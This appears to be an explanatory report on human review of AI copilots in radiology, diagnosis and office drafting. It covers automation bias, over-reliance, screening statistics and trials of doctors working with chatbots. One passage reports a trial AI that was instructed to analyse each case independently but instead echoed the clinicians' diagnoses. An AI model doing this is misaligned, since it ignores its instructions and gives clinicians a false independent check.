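# AI copilots and human judgement: over-reliance, review and accuracy in clinical and office work

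## What does it mean for an AI to suggest and a person to decide?

An AI copilot is an assistant that proposes text, a finding or an action and leaves the decision to a person. In a hospital, it may outline a suspicious patch on a scan, suggest a diagnosis or draft a reply to a patient. In an office, it may draft a report or an email. A person then accepts, changes or discards the proposal. When a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect, there is a "human in the loop".

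People work with AI this way because both make mistakes, and those mistakes only partly overlap, as Kocak and Cuocolo (2026) point out in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. Human readers of scans often make mistakes because they are tired or distracted. AI systems tend to make them when a case differs from those they were trained on, or when the answer depends on something about the patient that is not in the image. So each could in principle catch the other's mistakes. In practice, that requires the person to reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones, which is harder than it sounds and depends a good deal on how the work is set up.

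### The scale of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes ten levels at which a machine can take over a decision. Researchers still use the scale, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
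| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

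Copilots belong at levels 2 to 5. A list of possible diagnoses is level 2 or 3, and a single proposed diagnosis is level 4. A drafted reply that goes out once the doctor presses "send" is level 5. At level 6, the machine acts unless the person objects, even if the person is away.

A system can operate at several levels of automation, because a task has several steps. Parasuraman and his co-authors separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and a designer can automate each step to a different degree. The level alone does not predict how carefully people will check the system's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) assigns level 4 to systems that only ask users whether they agree with a recommendation, and notes that studies of such systems disagreed on whether experts relied on them too much.

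Medicine has its own, coarser scales. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels and places assistants that draft reports on the lowest. At the middle level, the system breaks up a task and uses other software by itself, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A system at the top level would run everything from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, so it would no longer be a copilot.

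### Four ways to arrange the work

In the simplest arrangement, the person sees the AI's marks while reading. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, illustrates this with the mammograms (breast X-rays) of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer. The software has outlined the tumour and scored how suspicious it looks. Seeing these marks with the image strongly influences where the radiologist looks, which helps when the marks are in the right place.

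The AI can instead serve as a second reader, whose findings appear only after the person has made a judgement. The ScreenTrustCAD trial added AI to two human readers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a preset threshold then went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. With a single reader, software can compare the radiologist's finished report with its own findings in the image and raise an alert only when the two differ. Kocak and Cuocolo expect less automation bias when the AI's findings come second, but they also expect the process to take longer and, if false alarms are common, readers to grow tired of alerts.

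In triage, the AI's output determines how many people look at a case, or how soon. The best-known example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that the software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so MASAI combined triage with marks. The triage was much more automated than the marking, because a radiologist can dismiss a mark, but nobody approved the number of readers the score assigned to each examination. If a cancer scored 4, only one radiologist looked at it, where two would have looked before.

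In the fourth arrangement, draft-and-edit, the AI writes a first version and a person corrects and signs it. Flamingo-CXR, a model that takes in images and produces text, drafts chest X-ray reports this way. When an AI only outlines something on a scan, the radiologist still has to describe it in their own words. With a draft, the words are already there, and whatever the editor leaves alone goes into the record or out to the patient. The editor also has no answer of their own to compare the draft with, unless they form one before reading it.

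### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, distinguished two errors that this bias can produce. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

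In one of Skitka's experiments, students flew simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, tracked their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. An automated monitor prompted them when something needed a response. Skitka told them that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. On six of the hundred events the monitor gave no prompt, and a student who failed to respond made an omission error. On six occasions it gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and a student who obeyed made a commission error. A second group did the same work without the monitor. People also miss events when they work without automation, so only the misses beyond that group's rate count as an effect of automation.

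Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, applied the two types of error to medicine. They describe automation bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. In their experiment, medical students prescribed drugs with software that warned of dangerous prescriptions. Students made an omission error if they prescribed a drug the patient should not have when the software gave no warning, and a commission error if they left out a safe drug when the software gave a false warning.

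The names can mislead here, since the commission error consisted in *not* prescribing something. The distinction turns on what the software did: a wrong prompt leads to commission errors, and a missing prompt leads to omission errors. (Why people fall into either is a matter of some dispute.)

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is a tendency in a person, whereas over-reliance is behaviour that an observer can count. A person over-relies when they accept AI output they should have rejected, and under-relies when they reject output they should have accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms this way and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Neither general trust in the AI nor general suspicion of it is therefore good in itself. For written output, Microsoft's *Overreliance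 on AI* also counts accepting an incomplete answer as over-reliance.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person was right at first, received wrong advice and changed their answer. The choice of definition can change a result greatly. Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer to 100 yes-or-no questions. Before seeing its answers, a person has 60 right and 40 wrong. The person then switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 60 and keeps their own on the 40, where the AI agrees with them. Under the broad definition, the person accepted wrong advice on 55 of 100 questions, or 55%. Under the narrow one, they over-relied on 15 of 60, or 25%. The narrow definition counts only the errors that the advice caused, but it requires a record of what the person thought beforehand. That record usually doesn't exist when the AI's marks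 are on screen from the start or its draft is already written.

A single mammogram can illustrate commission and omission errors, as well as over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose it shows a harmless patch of overlapping tissue in the left breast and a small cancer in the right, and the AI outlines the harmless tissue but not the cancer. A radiologist who would otherwise have passed the left breast as normal, but calls the woman back because of the outline, makes a commission error. If the radiologist also checks the right breast less carefully because the AI marked nothing there, and misses the cancer, that is an omission error. Both are over-reliance, the first on a false mark and the second on a false all-clear. If the AI had instead outlined the cancer correctly, but the radiologist dismissed the mark after dismissing a dozen false ones that morning, the cancer would also be missed,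 this time through under-reliance.

The same errors take a slightly different form when an AI drafts a reply. A patient on a blood thinner might write to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and mention in passing that her stools have turned black. Ibuprofen would raise her risk of bleeding, and black stools can be a sign that bleeding has begun. The AI's draft says ibuprofen is fine at the usual dose and does not mention the stools. A doctor who leaves the ibuprofen sentence in commits a commission error. A doctor who corrects it but does not notice the missing warning commits an omission error, which is harder to avoid because nothing in the draft looks wrong and only the patient's message shows what is missing. A doctor would be under-relying on the AI if its draft correctly told the patient to avoid ibuprofen and come in today, and the doctor softened this to "mention it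 at your next appointment".

### Screening in numbers

Studies of AI in breast screening report a handful of measures, which are easiest to explain with an example of 1,000 women who feel well and come for a mammogram. The programme either clears each woman until the next round or recalls her for further tests. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator settles any disagreement. European guidelines recommend double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, although several countries struggle to find enough radiologists.

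The MASAI group that had standard double reading, without AI, provides realistic numbers for the whole table. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. The readers correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, so they recalled about 15 women per 1,000 who had no cancer. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that a further 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is one found after a clear screening result and before the next round.

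| Per 1,000 women | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Cleared | 1.8 | 978.2 | 980.0 |
| Total | 6.8 | 993.2 | 1,000.0 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer the reading identifies, which is 5.0 out of 6.8, or about 74%. This agrees with the 73.8% that epocrates gives for this group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer the reading clears, which is 978.2 out of 993.2, or about 98.5%. Of the 20 women recalled, 15 have no cancer, and some of those 15 will have had a needle biopsy to establish that.

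Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a reader who cleared every woman without looking would be right 99.3% of the time and find no cancers. A percentage point also represents very different numbers of women in the two columns, about ten per 1,000 for specificity but fewer than 0.1 per 1,000 for sensitivity. This is why screening trials need to be so large, and why a seemingly small fall in specificity can mean thousands of extra recalls across a country.

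Sensitivity also takes time to measure, because nobody knows on the day of screening which of the cleared women have cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers in Sweden, meaning those that appeared between two rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Not all interval cancers are oversights. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of women with 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme. Even with hindsight, they found visible signs of cancer in only 37 cases, or 31%. If the Swiss proportion held in Sweden, closer attention by human readers could have caught roughly one more cancer for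 every 1,800 women screened.

### What an approval click records

Many copilots require a person to click "approve" or "sign" before the output takes effect. The click may well settle who is legally responsible for the result, but it is weak evidence that the person judged the output. The log entry is the same whether a doctor compared the draft with the patient's message, skimmed it or was thinking about the next patient. Opening the right documents does not guarantee that the person judged the output either. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

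An approval button can encourage over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists frictionless interfaces among the things that foster it, because they signal to users that oversight is unnecessary. If a reviewer approves by reflex, a system nominally at level 5 works much like one at level 7, which acts first and informs the person afterwards.

Counting rejections does not show how well a reviewer catches errors either. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A reviewer who rejects 30 drafts at random also approves 970, but on average catches only about one error, approves the other 29 bad drafts and rejects 29 good ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which drafts contained errors.

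## When is a person with an AI more accurate than either alone?

Three rates determine whether a person's review improves an AI's results or makes them worse: how often the AI is right, how often the reviewer ends up with the right answer when the AI is right, and how often the reviewer does so when the AI is wrong. Calculating these rates requires knowing which of the AI's answers were right.

### The break-even condition

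Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let a be the probability that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and c the probability that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The final answer is right if the person keeps a correct suggestion or repairs a wrong one, so:

team accuracy = pa + (1 − p)c

The AI alone would have scored p. The team therefore beats the AI only if pa + (1 − p)c is greater than p, which rearranges to:

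(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)

A person who reviews an AI's answers may correct some of its errors, but may also change some correct answers to wrong ones. The review improves accuracy only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer with c = 0.40 corrects 40 of the 100 errors. If the same reviewer has a = 0.95, they also change 45 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, and the team gets 895 right, or 89.5%, slightly worse than the AI without review. With a = 0.97, they change only 27 correct answers, and the team reaches 91.3%. The reviewer corrects the same number of errors in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often they leave correct answers alone.

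A reviewer has less room for mistakes when the AI is more accurate. At p = 0.98, the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the same reviewer corrects 8 of them. If the reviewer also wrongly changes more than 8 of the 980 correct answers, or about 0.8%, the team is less accurate than the AI alone.

| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors rescued (c = 0.40) | Break-even share of correct answers spoiled |
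|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 17.1% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

Another way to write the condition is c/(1 − a) > p/(1 − p). The left side is how many times as likely the reviewer is to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This ratio must exceed 9 when the AI is 90% accurate, and 49 when it is 98% accurate. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help, because a more sceptical reviewer overrides more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the condition depends on the ratio of the two rates.

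c counts right final answers, so rejecting a wrong answer from the AI adds to c only if the person then gives the right one. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. But in diagnosis, a doctor can correctly reject the AI's suggestion and then settle on another disease that the patient doesn't have.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, though they often aren't. A team can be less accurate than the AI alone and still do more good if the reviewer catches cancers the AI missed but needlessly recalls some patients it had correctly cleared. Anyone who can quantify the two harms can multiply each side of the condition by the corresponding harm.

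### Why shared errors matter

A person who is right 80% of the time is usually right on fewer than 80% of the cases an AI gets wrong. Their mistakes usually aren't independent, because the same things make a case hard for both. A blurred scan is harder for either to read, and a common disease with unusual symptoms can mislead a doctor as easily as a model trained on doctors' notes.

Suppose the person could solve only 30 of the AI's 100 errors unaided. Seeing the AI's wrong answer first may lead them to get some of those 30 wrong, an effect that experiments with planted wrong answers have tested for. But checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that a blood test in the record rules it out. The person may therefore correct fewer or more than 30 of the AI's errors, but when the two share most of their errors,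 the number the person could solve unaided is low to begin with.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Many studies use a weaker standard, testing only whether people do better with the AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "human augmentation". If a doctor alone scores 75%, an AI alone 90% and the two together 85%, there is augmentation but no complementarity, because the combined score is ten points above the doctor's but five below the AI's.

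The weaker standard makes sense when legal or safety reasons rule out using the AI alone, because the alternative is then an unaided person. But it is a poor test of human judgement, since anyone who approves every suggestion from an AI more accurate than they are will pass. In the example above, a doctor who did this without reading the suggestions would score 90%, fifteen points higher than without the AI. To show that the review itself improves accuracy, the team has to score higher than the AI alone.

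### What the older experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They drew 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, from these experiments and used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

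On average in these experiments, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74).

The results differed greatly between kinds of task. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and there the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). In creation tasks, where people produced open-ended work such as text or images, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19, −0.09 to 0.48). It was based on only 34 effect sizes and could still be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide, with the person supplying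 the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One of the studies in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

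| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The formula implies that the participants had to correct at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds to reach 90%, even if they kept all of its correct answers. With the hotel reviews, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by 4 in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the pattern, although the experiments did not test it directly.

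Two popular remedies, showing how confident the AI was and explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. The collection also predates most of today's chatbots, so its averages describe older and generally weaker AI. But whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone has become more relevant as AI has improved, because the AI is now the more accurate one in more tasks, as it was with the hotel reviews.

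### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

The participants in those experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how each study was run in the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer afterwards). Only 10 of the 74 included any condition with outcome feedback. Without it, participants can't learn which kinds of case the AI handles reliably.

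Berger and colleagues then compared the two groups of studies, again measuring the team against its better member.

| Studies | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Difference between them | 0.34 | −0.01 to 0.69 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
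| Difference between them | 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.94 |

(The differences don't exactly match the gaps between the rows because each estimate averages over many statistical models.)

The pattern is encouraging, but the intervals are wide. The interval for teams with feedback runs from −0.28 to 0.34, so they may have beaten their better member or done somewhat worse. The interval for the difference between studies with and without feedback also just includes zero. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36 for this difference, which is weak evidence because the data are only a little over twice as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. For studies in which the AI explained its answers, the Bayes factor is 21, which is much stronger evidence, but the group with both explanations and feedback contributed only 24 effect sizes.

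More studies of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because none of the 74 papers compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who did not. Researchers who give feedback may also choose easier tasks or better-matched participants. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original analysis, and the direction of the results held up, but they could not check unrecorded ones. Their conclusion that explanations help *only* when people get feedback is therefore a hypothesis that fits the data but still needs to be tested in an experiment.

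Accuracy also depends on what people learn. In three studies with data on each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. This raises a, because people override fewer of the AI's correct answers, and can bring a team up to the AI's level. To exceed that level, people must also learn where the AI fails. This is often difficult in medicine. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may find out only when the cancer appears a year or two later, or may never be told.

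### A wider test with a newer model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity with a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They assembled 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. The model and more than 420 people recruited online answered them. The main analysis left out one set of questions that the model answered almost perfectly.

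On the remaining test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the human participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues combined the two with a rule that used the model's answer when its confidence was high and the human answer when it was not. The best version of the rule scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

Shared errors explain part of this disappointing result. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. If human and AI errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15%. The majority was right on roughly 60% of the questions the AI got right, but on only 29% of those it got wrong.

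Even so, a rule that always picked whichever answer was right would have scored nearly 78%. The actual rule captured less than a twentieth of the available gain because it could not tell which answer to pick. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

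Xu and colleagues also tried leaving the choice to people. For the questions the model was least confident about, they showed participants its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mostly from questions the AI got right, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong, which could easily have been chance. In the terms used above, the suggestions clearly raised a but may not have raised c.

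The participants were not experts, which matters a good deal because the questions were written to challenge people with doctorates. The study was also far too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points, so it does not show that the true gain is zero. Although the AI scored 19 points higher on average, people slightly outscored it in one set of deception tasks. They caught attempts at manipulation, while the model was better at technical threats.

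### Doctors with a chatbot

Diagnosis is a natural place to look for complementarity, since doctors have expertise that online volunteers lack. Goh and colleagues did not find it in an influential early trial in 2024, in which physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a chatbot and some with only conventional resources such as medical reference sites. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, recounts that the chatbot did not significantly improve the physicians' scores. The median score was 74% with conventional resources and 92% for the chatbot alone.

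This looks like large-scale under-reliance, but another possible explanation is that the physicians didn't know how to question the chatbot. A doctor who asks it a narrow question may never see the answer it would have given to the full case, and so never gets the chance to accept or reject that advice. If so, the remedy would be a better way of presenting cases to the AI rather than getting doctors to trust it more.

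Everett and colleagues designed their 2026 trial around this possibility. They gave a version of GPT-4 detailed standing instructions on how to work with a clinician, and had participants paste the whole case into it. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour. The researchers divided them into two groups:

- With AI as the first opinion, clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own.
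- With AI as the second opinion, clinicians answered using conventional resources, gave the AI both the case and their answers, and then kept or revised what they had written.

In both groups, the AI could also produce a table of where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer then scored it on a 19-point scale. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

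| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives the AI's score alone as 90% and the results give it as 87% because the first is a median and the second a mean of the same 30 answers. The median, or middle score, was 89.5%, which is rounded up in the abstract. A few poor answers can lower a mean much more than a median. The clinicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. It puts clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first about two points behind the AI, while the abstract's figures suggest five.

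Neither gap was statistically significant. So the trial shows clear augmentation, with gains of about 10 and 7 points over conventional resources, but no sign of complementarity. The trial had only 30 AI answers for comparison, so it could not rule out a small advantage for either side.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains to tailoring the AI for collaboration, since an ordinary chatbot had produced no significant gain on the same cases in an earlier trial. That is plausible, but the new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot. Its participants were also more familiar with generative AI, as only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, before they looked at each case again with the AI's help, so some of their improvement may have come from looking twice.

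### Who should go first?

Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher overall than those who saw it second (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was large enough to detect a 10-point difference, so a smaller one could have gone undetected. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, AI-first clinicians scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

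Answering first is supposed to protect a person's independent judgement, but when the AI is better than the clinicians, deferring to it more will usually raise the average score. But deferring more would lower scores on cases where the AI was wrong, and six cases on which it did well cannot show by how much.

Clinicians in the second-opinion group recorded their answers before seeing the AI, so researchers can count the decisions that got worse, which an average would hide. After seeing the AI, clinicians improved their actionable decisions in 52 cases (36%) and made them worse in 12 (8%). Most of the 12 lost only one point out of four, but in each case a clinician gave up a better answer they had already written down, which is over-reliance even under the narrow definition.

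The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three given by a clinician working on the same case. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had seen that clinician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

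This is a serious flaw in a second opinion. If the AI repeats the clinician's mistake, the clinician sees agreement and becomes more confident without an independent check. This may also help explain why the second-opinion group did less well on the actionable decisions, though the trial cannot separate this effect from clinicians' attachment to their first answers. A system could avoid the problem by completing its analysis before receiving the clinician's. Later sections return to such designs.

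### What can a weaker reviewer contribute?

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap between AI and unaided doctors has widened in some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). The software has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another's reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 more ordinary cases from emergency departments, the software scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

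*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the system, explains how the simulated journal cases worked. The doctor or the AI began with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", held the case file and revealed a finding only on request. If someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. A separate model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if any difference would not have changed the patient's treatment much.

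Most of the system's strength came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and that the simulated panel added about four points while reducing the cost of tests. The comparison also left out the specialists and medical teams who would normally handle such cases, so it shows only how far the AI outperforms a lone generalist. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency cases.

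Microsoft's study compared physicians with the AI but did not test physicians using it, so it provides p but neither a nor c. The formula can still be used to estimate how accurate a generalist reviewer would need to be. Suppose, generously, that physicians could solve 36.1% of the journal cases that MAI-DxO missed, the same as their overall rate. They would correct about 6 cases in every 100, and the team would be more accurate than the AI alone if they wrongly changed fewer than about 7% of its correct diagnoses. If the cases the AI missed were also harder for physicians, and they could solve only 10% of them, that limit would fall to 2%.

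For comparison, a physician who always kept their own diagnosis would be wrong in almost 64% of cases. A reviewer this much less accurate than the AI cannot help by overriding it whenever their own diagnosis differs, because most of the disagreements will be the physician's own mistakes. The physician needs a more specific reason to think the AI is wrong.

Physicians sometimes have such a reason. The simulation gave the AI and the physicians the same facts, but at a bedside the doctor may notice that the patient is confused or hear from a relative that he has stopped taking his tablets. If the AI isn't given this information, its answer can be wrong in a way that even a less skilled diagnostician can see. The reviewer's accuracy on past written cases is then a poor guide to c, because those cases left out the information that gives the reviewer an advantage.

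A reviewer can also check the statements that a diagnosis rests on. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that one patient had a fever. A clinician pointed out that the case description did not say so. The patient felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for fever. The AI then corrected itself. The clinician needed careful reading and a basic medical fact to catch the error, but did not need to be better than the AI at diagnosis.

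Doctors may have more to offer in some parts of the work. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Rao and colleagues, who found that language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor can contribute by adding a dangerous condition to the list so that a test can rule it out, without having to overrule the AI's leading answer. It is not yet clear whether doctors would do this better than the newest models.

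This suggests that the weaker party can instead give the AI a missing fact and ask it to reconsider, which improves p for that case and leaves the final diagnosis to the stronger diagnostician. The echoing that Everett and colleagues found is a reason to be careful about what they tell it. If a doctor says "I think this is heart failure", the AI may repeat that opinion, whereas reporting that the patient has stopped taking his tablets gives it new information.

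## Why do people accept wrong suggestions?

Two reviews cover much of the research on this question from before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies from several fields with healthcare in mind. They noted that clinical decision support software usually improves overall performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

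Several mechanisms can lead a person to accept a wrong suggestion. They often work together, so an experiment that measures how many people accept a wrong suggestion rarely shows why they did.

### Attention moves away

Someone with several jobs to do at once can't watch all of them closely, so when software seems to be handling one, it makes sense to spend the time on the others. The resulting lack of monitoring is called automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They also argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems.

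Inattention most easily explains omission errors. A doctor whose software warns of dangerous drug combinations may stop looking for them and concentrate on the doses. If the software then misses a combination, the doctor may miss it too. Inattention can also produce commission errors, because a person who only glances at the other evidence may not notice that it contradicts the suggestion. Eye-tracking can show where radiologists look, but not whether they take in what they see.

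### The first answer becomes the starting point

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or number a person sees. Without a suggestion, a doctor has to ask what could explain the symptoms, but a doctor who is first shown "pneumonia" is more likely to ask whether pneumonia fits. It often will, because many diseases cause fever and a cough.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both clinicians and laypeople were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

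A single number may have a similar effect. Software that tries to detect AI-written essays might show a teacher "AI content: 87%" before the teacher reads the essay. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) suggests that such a figure can anchor the teacher's judgement even if the teacher knows these tools make mistakes.

People anchor on right answers as well as wrong ones, which may be why the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did no worse when they saw the AI's opinion first.

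### Fluent text seems true

Colleagues who are unsure often hesitate or use vague wording. A language model can write a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one, so a reader who relies on these signs will miss the error. A chatbot also tends to give a single answer, whereas a web search may turn up sources that disagree, which gives the reader a reason to pause.

A popular explanation is that fluent wording makes people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but identified no studies that had tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in confident and in hesitant wording, then compare how many accepted each. An experiment that uses only confident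 wording can't separate the effect of fluency from the effect of receiving any advice.

### Checking costs more than accepting

Accepting a suggestion may take one click, while checking it may mean opening test results and reading a long record. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, the reviewer spends 40 minutes on checks for every error caught. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer spends 200 minutes. That is probably too long to catch an awkward phrase in an email, but not to catch a fatal dose of a drug.

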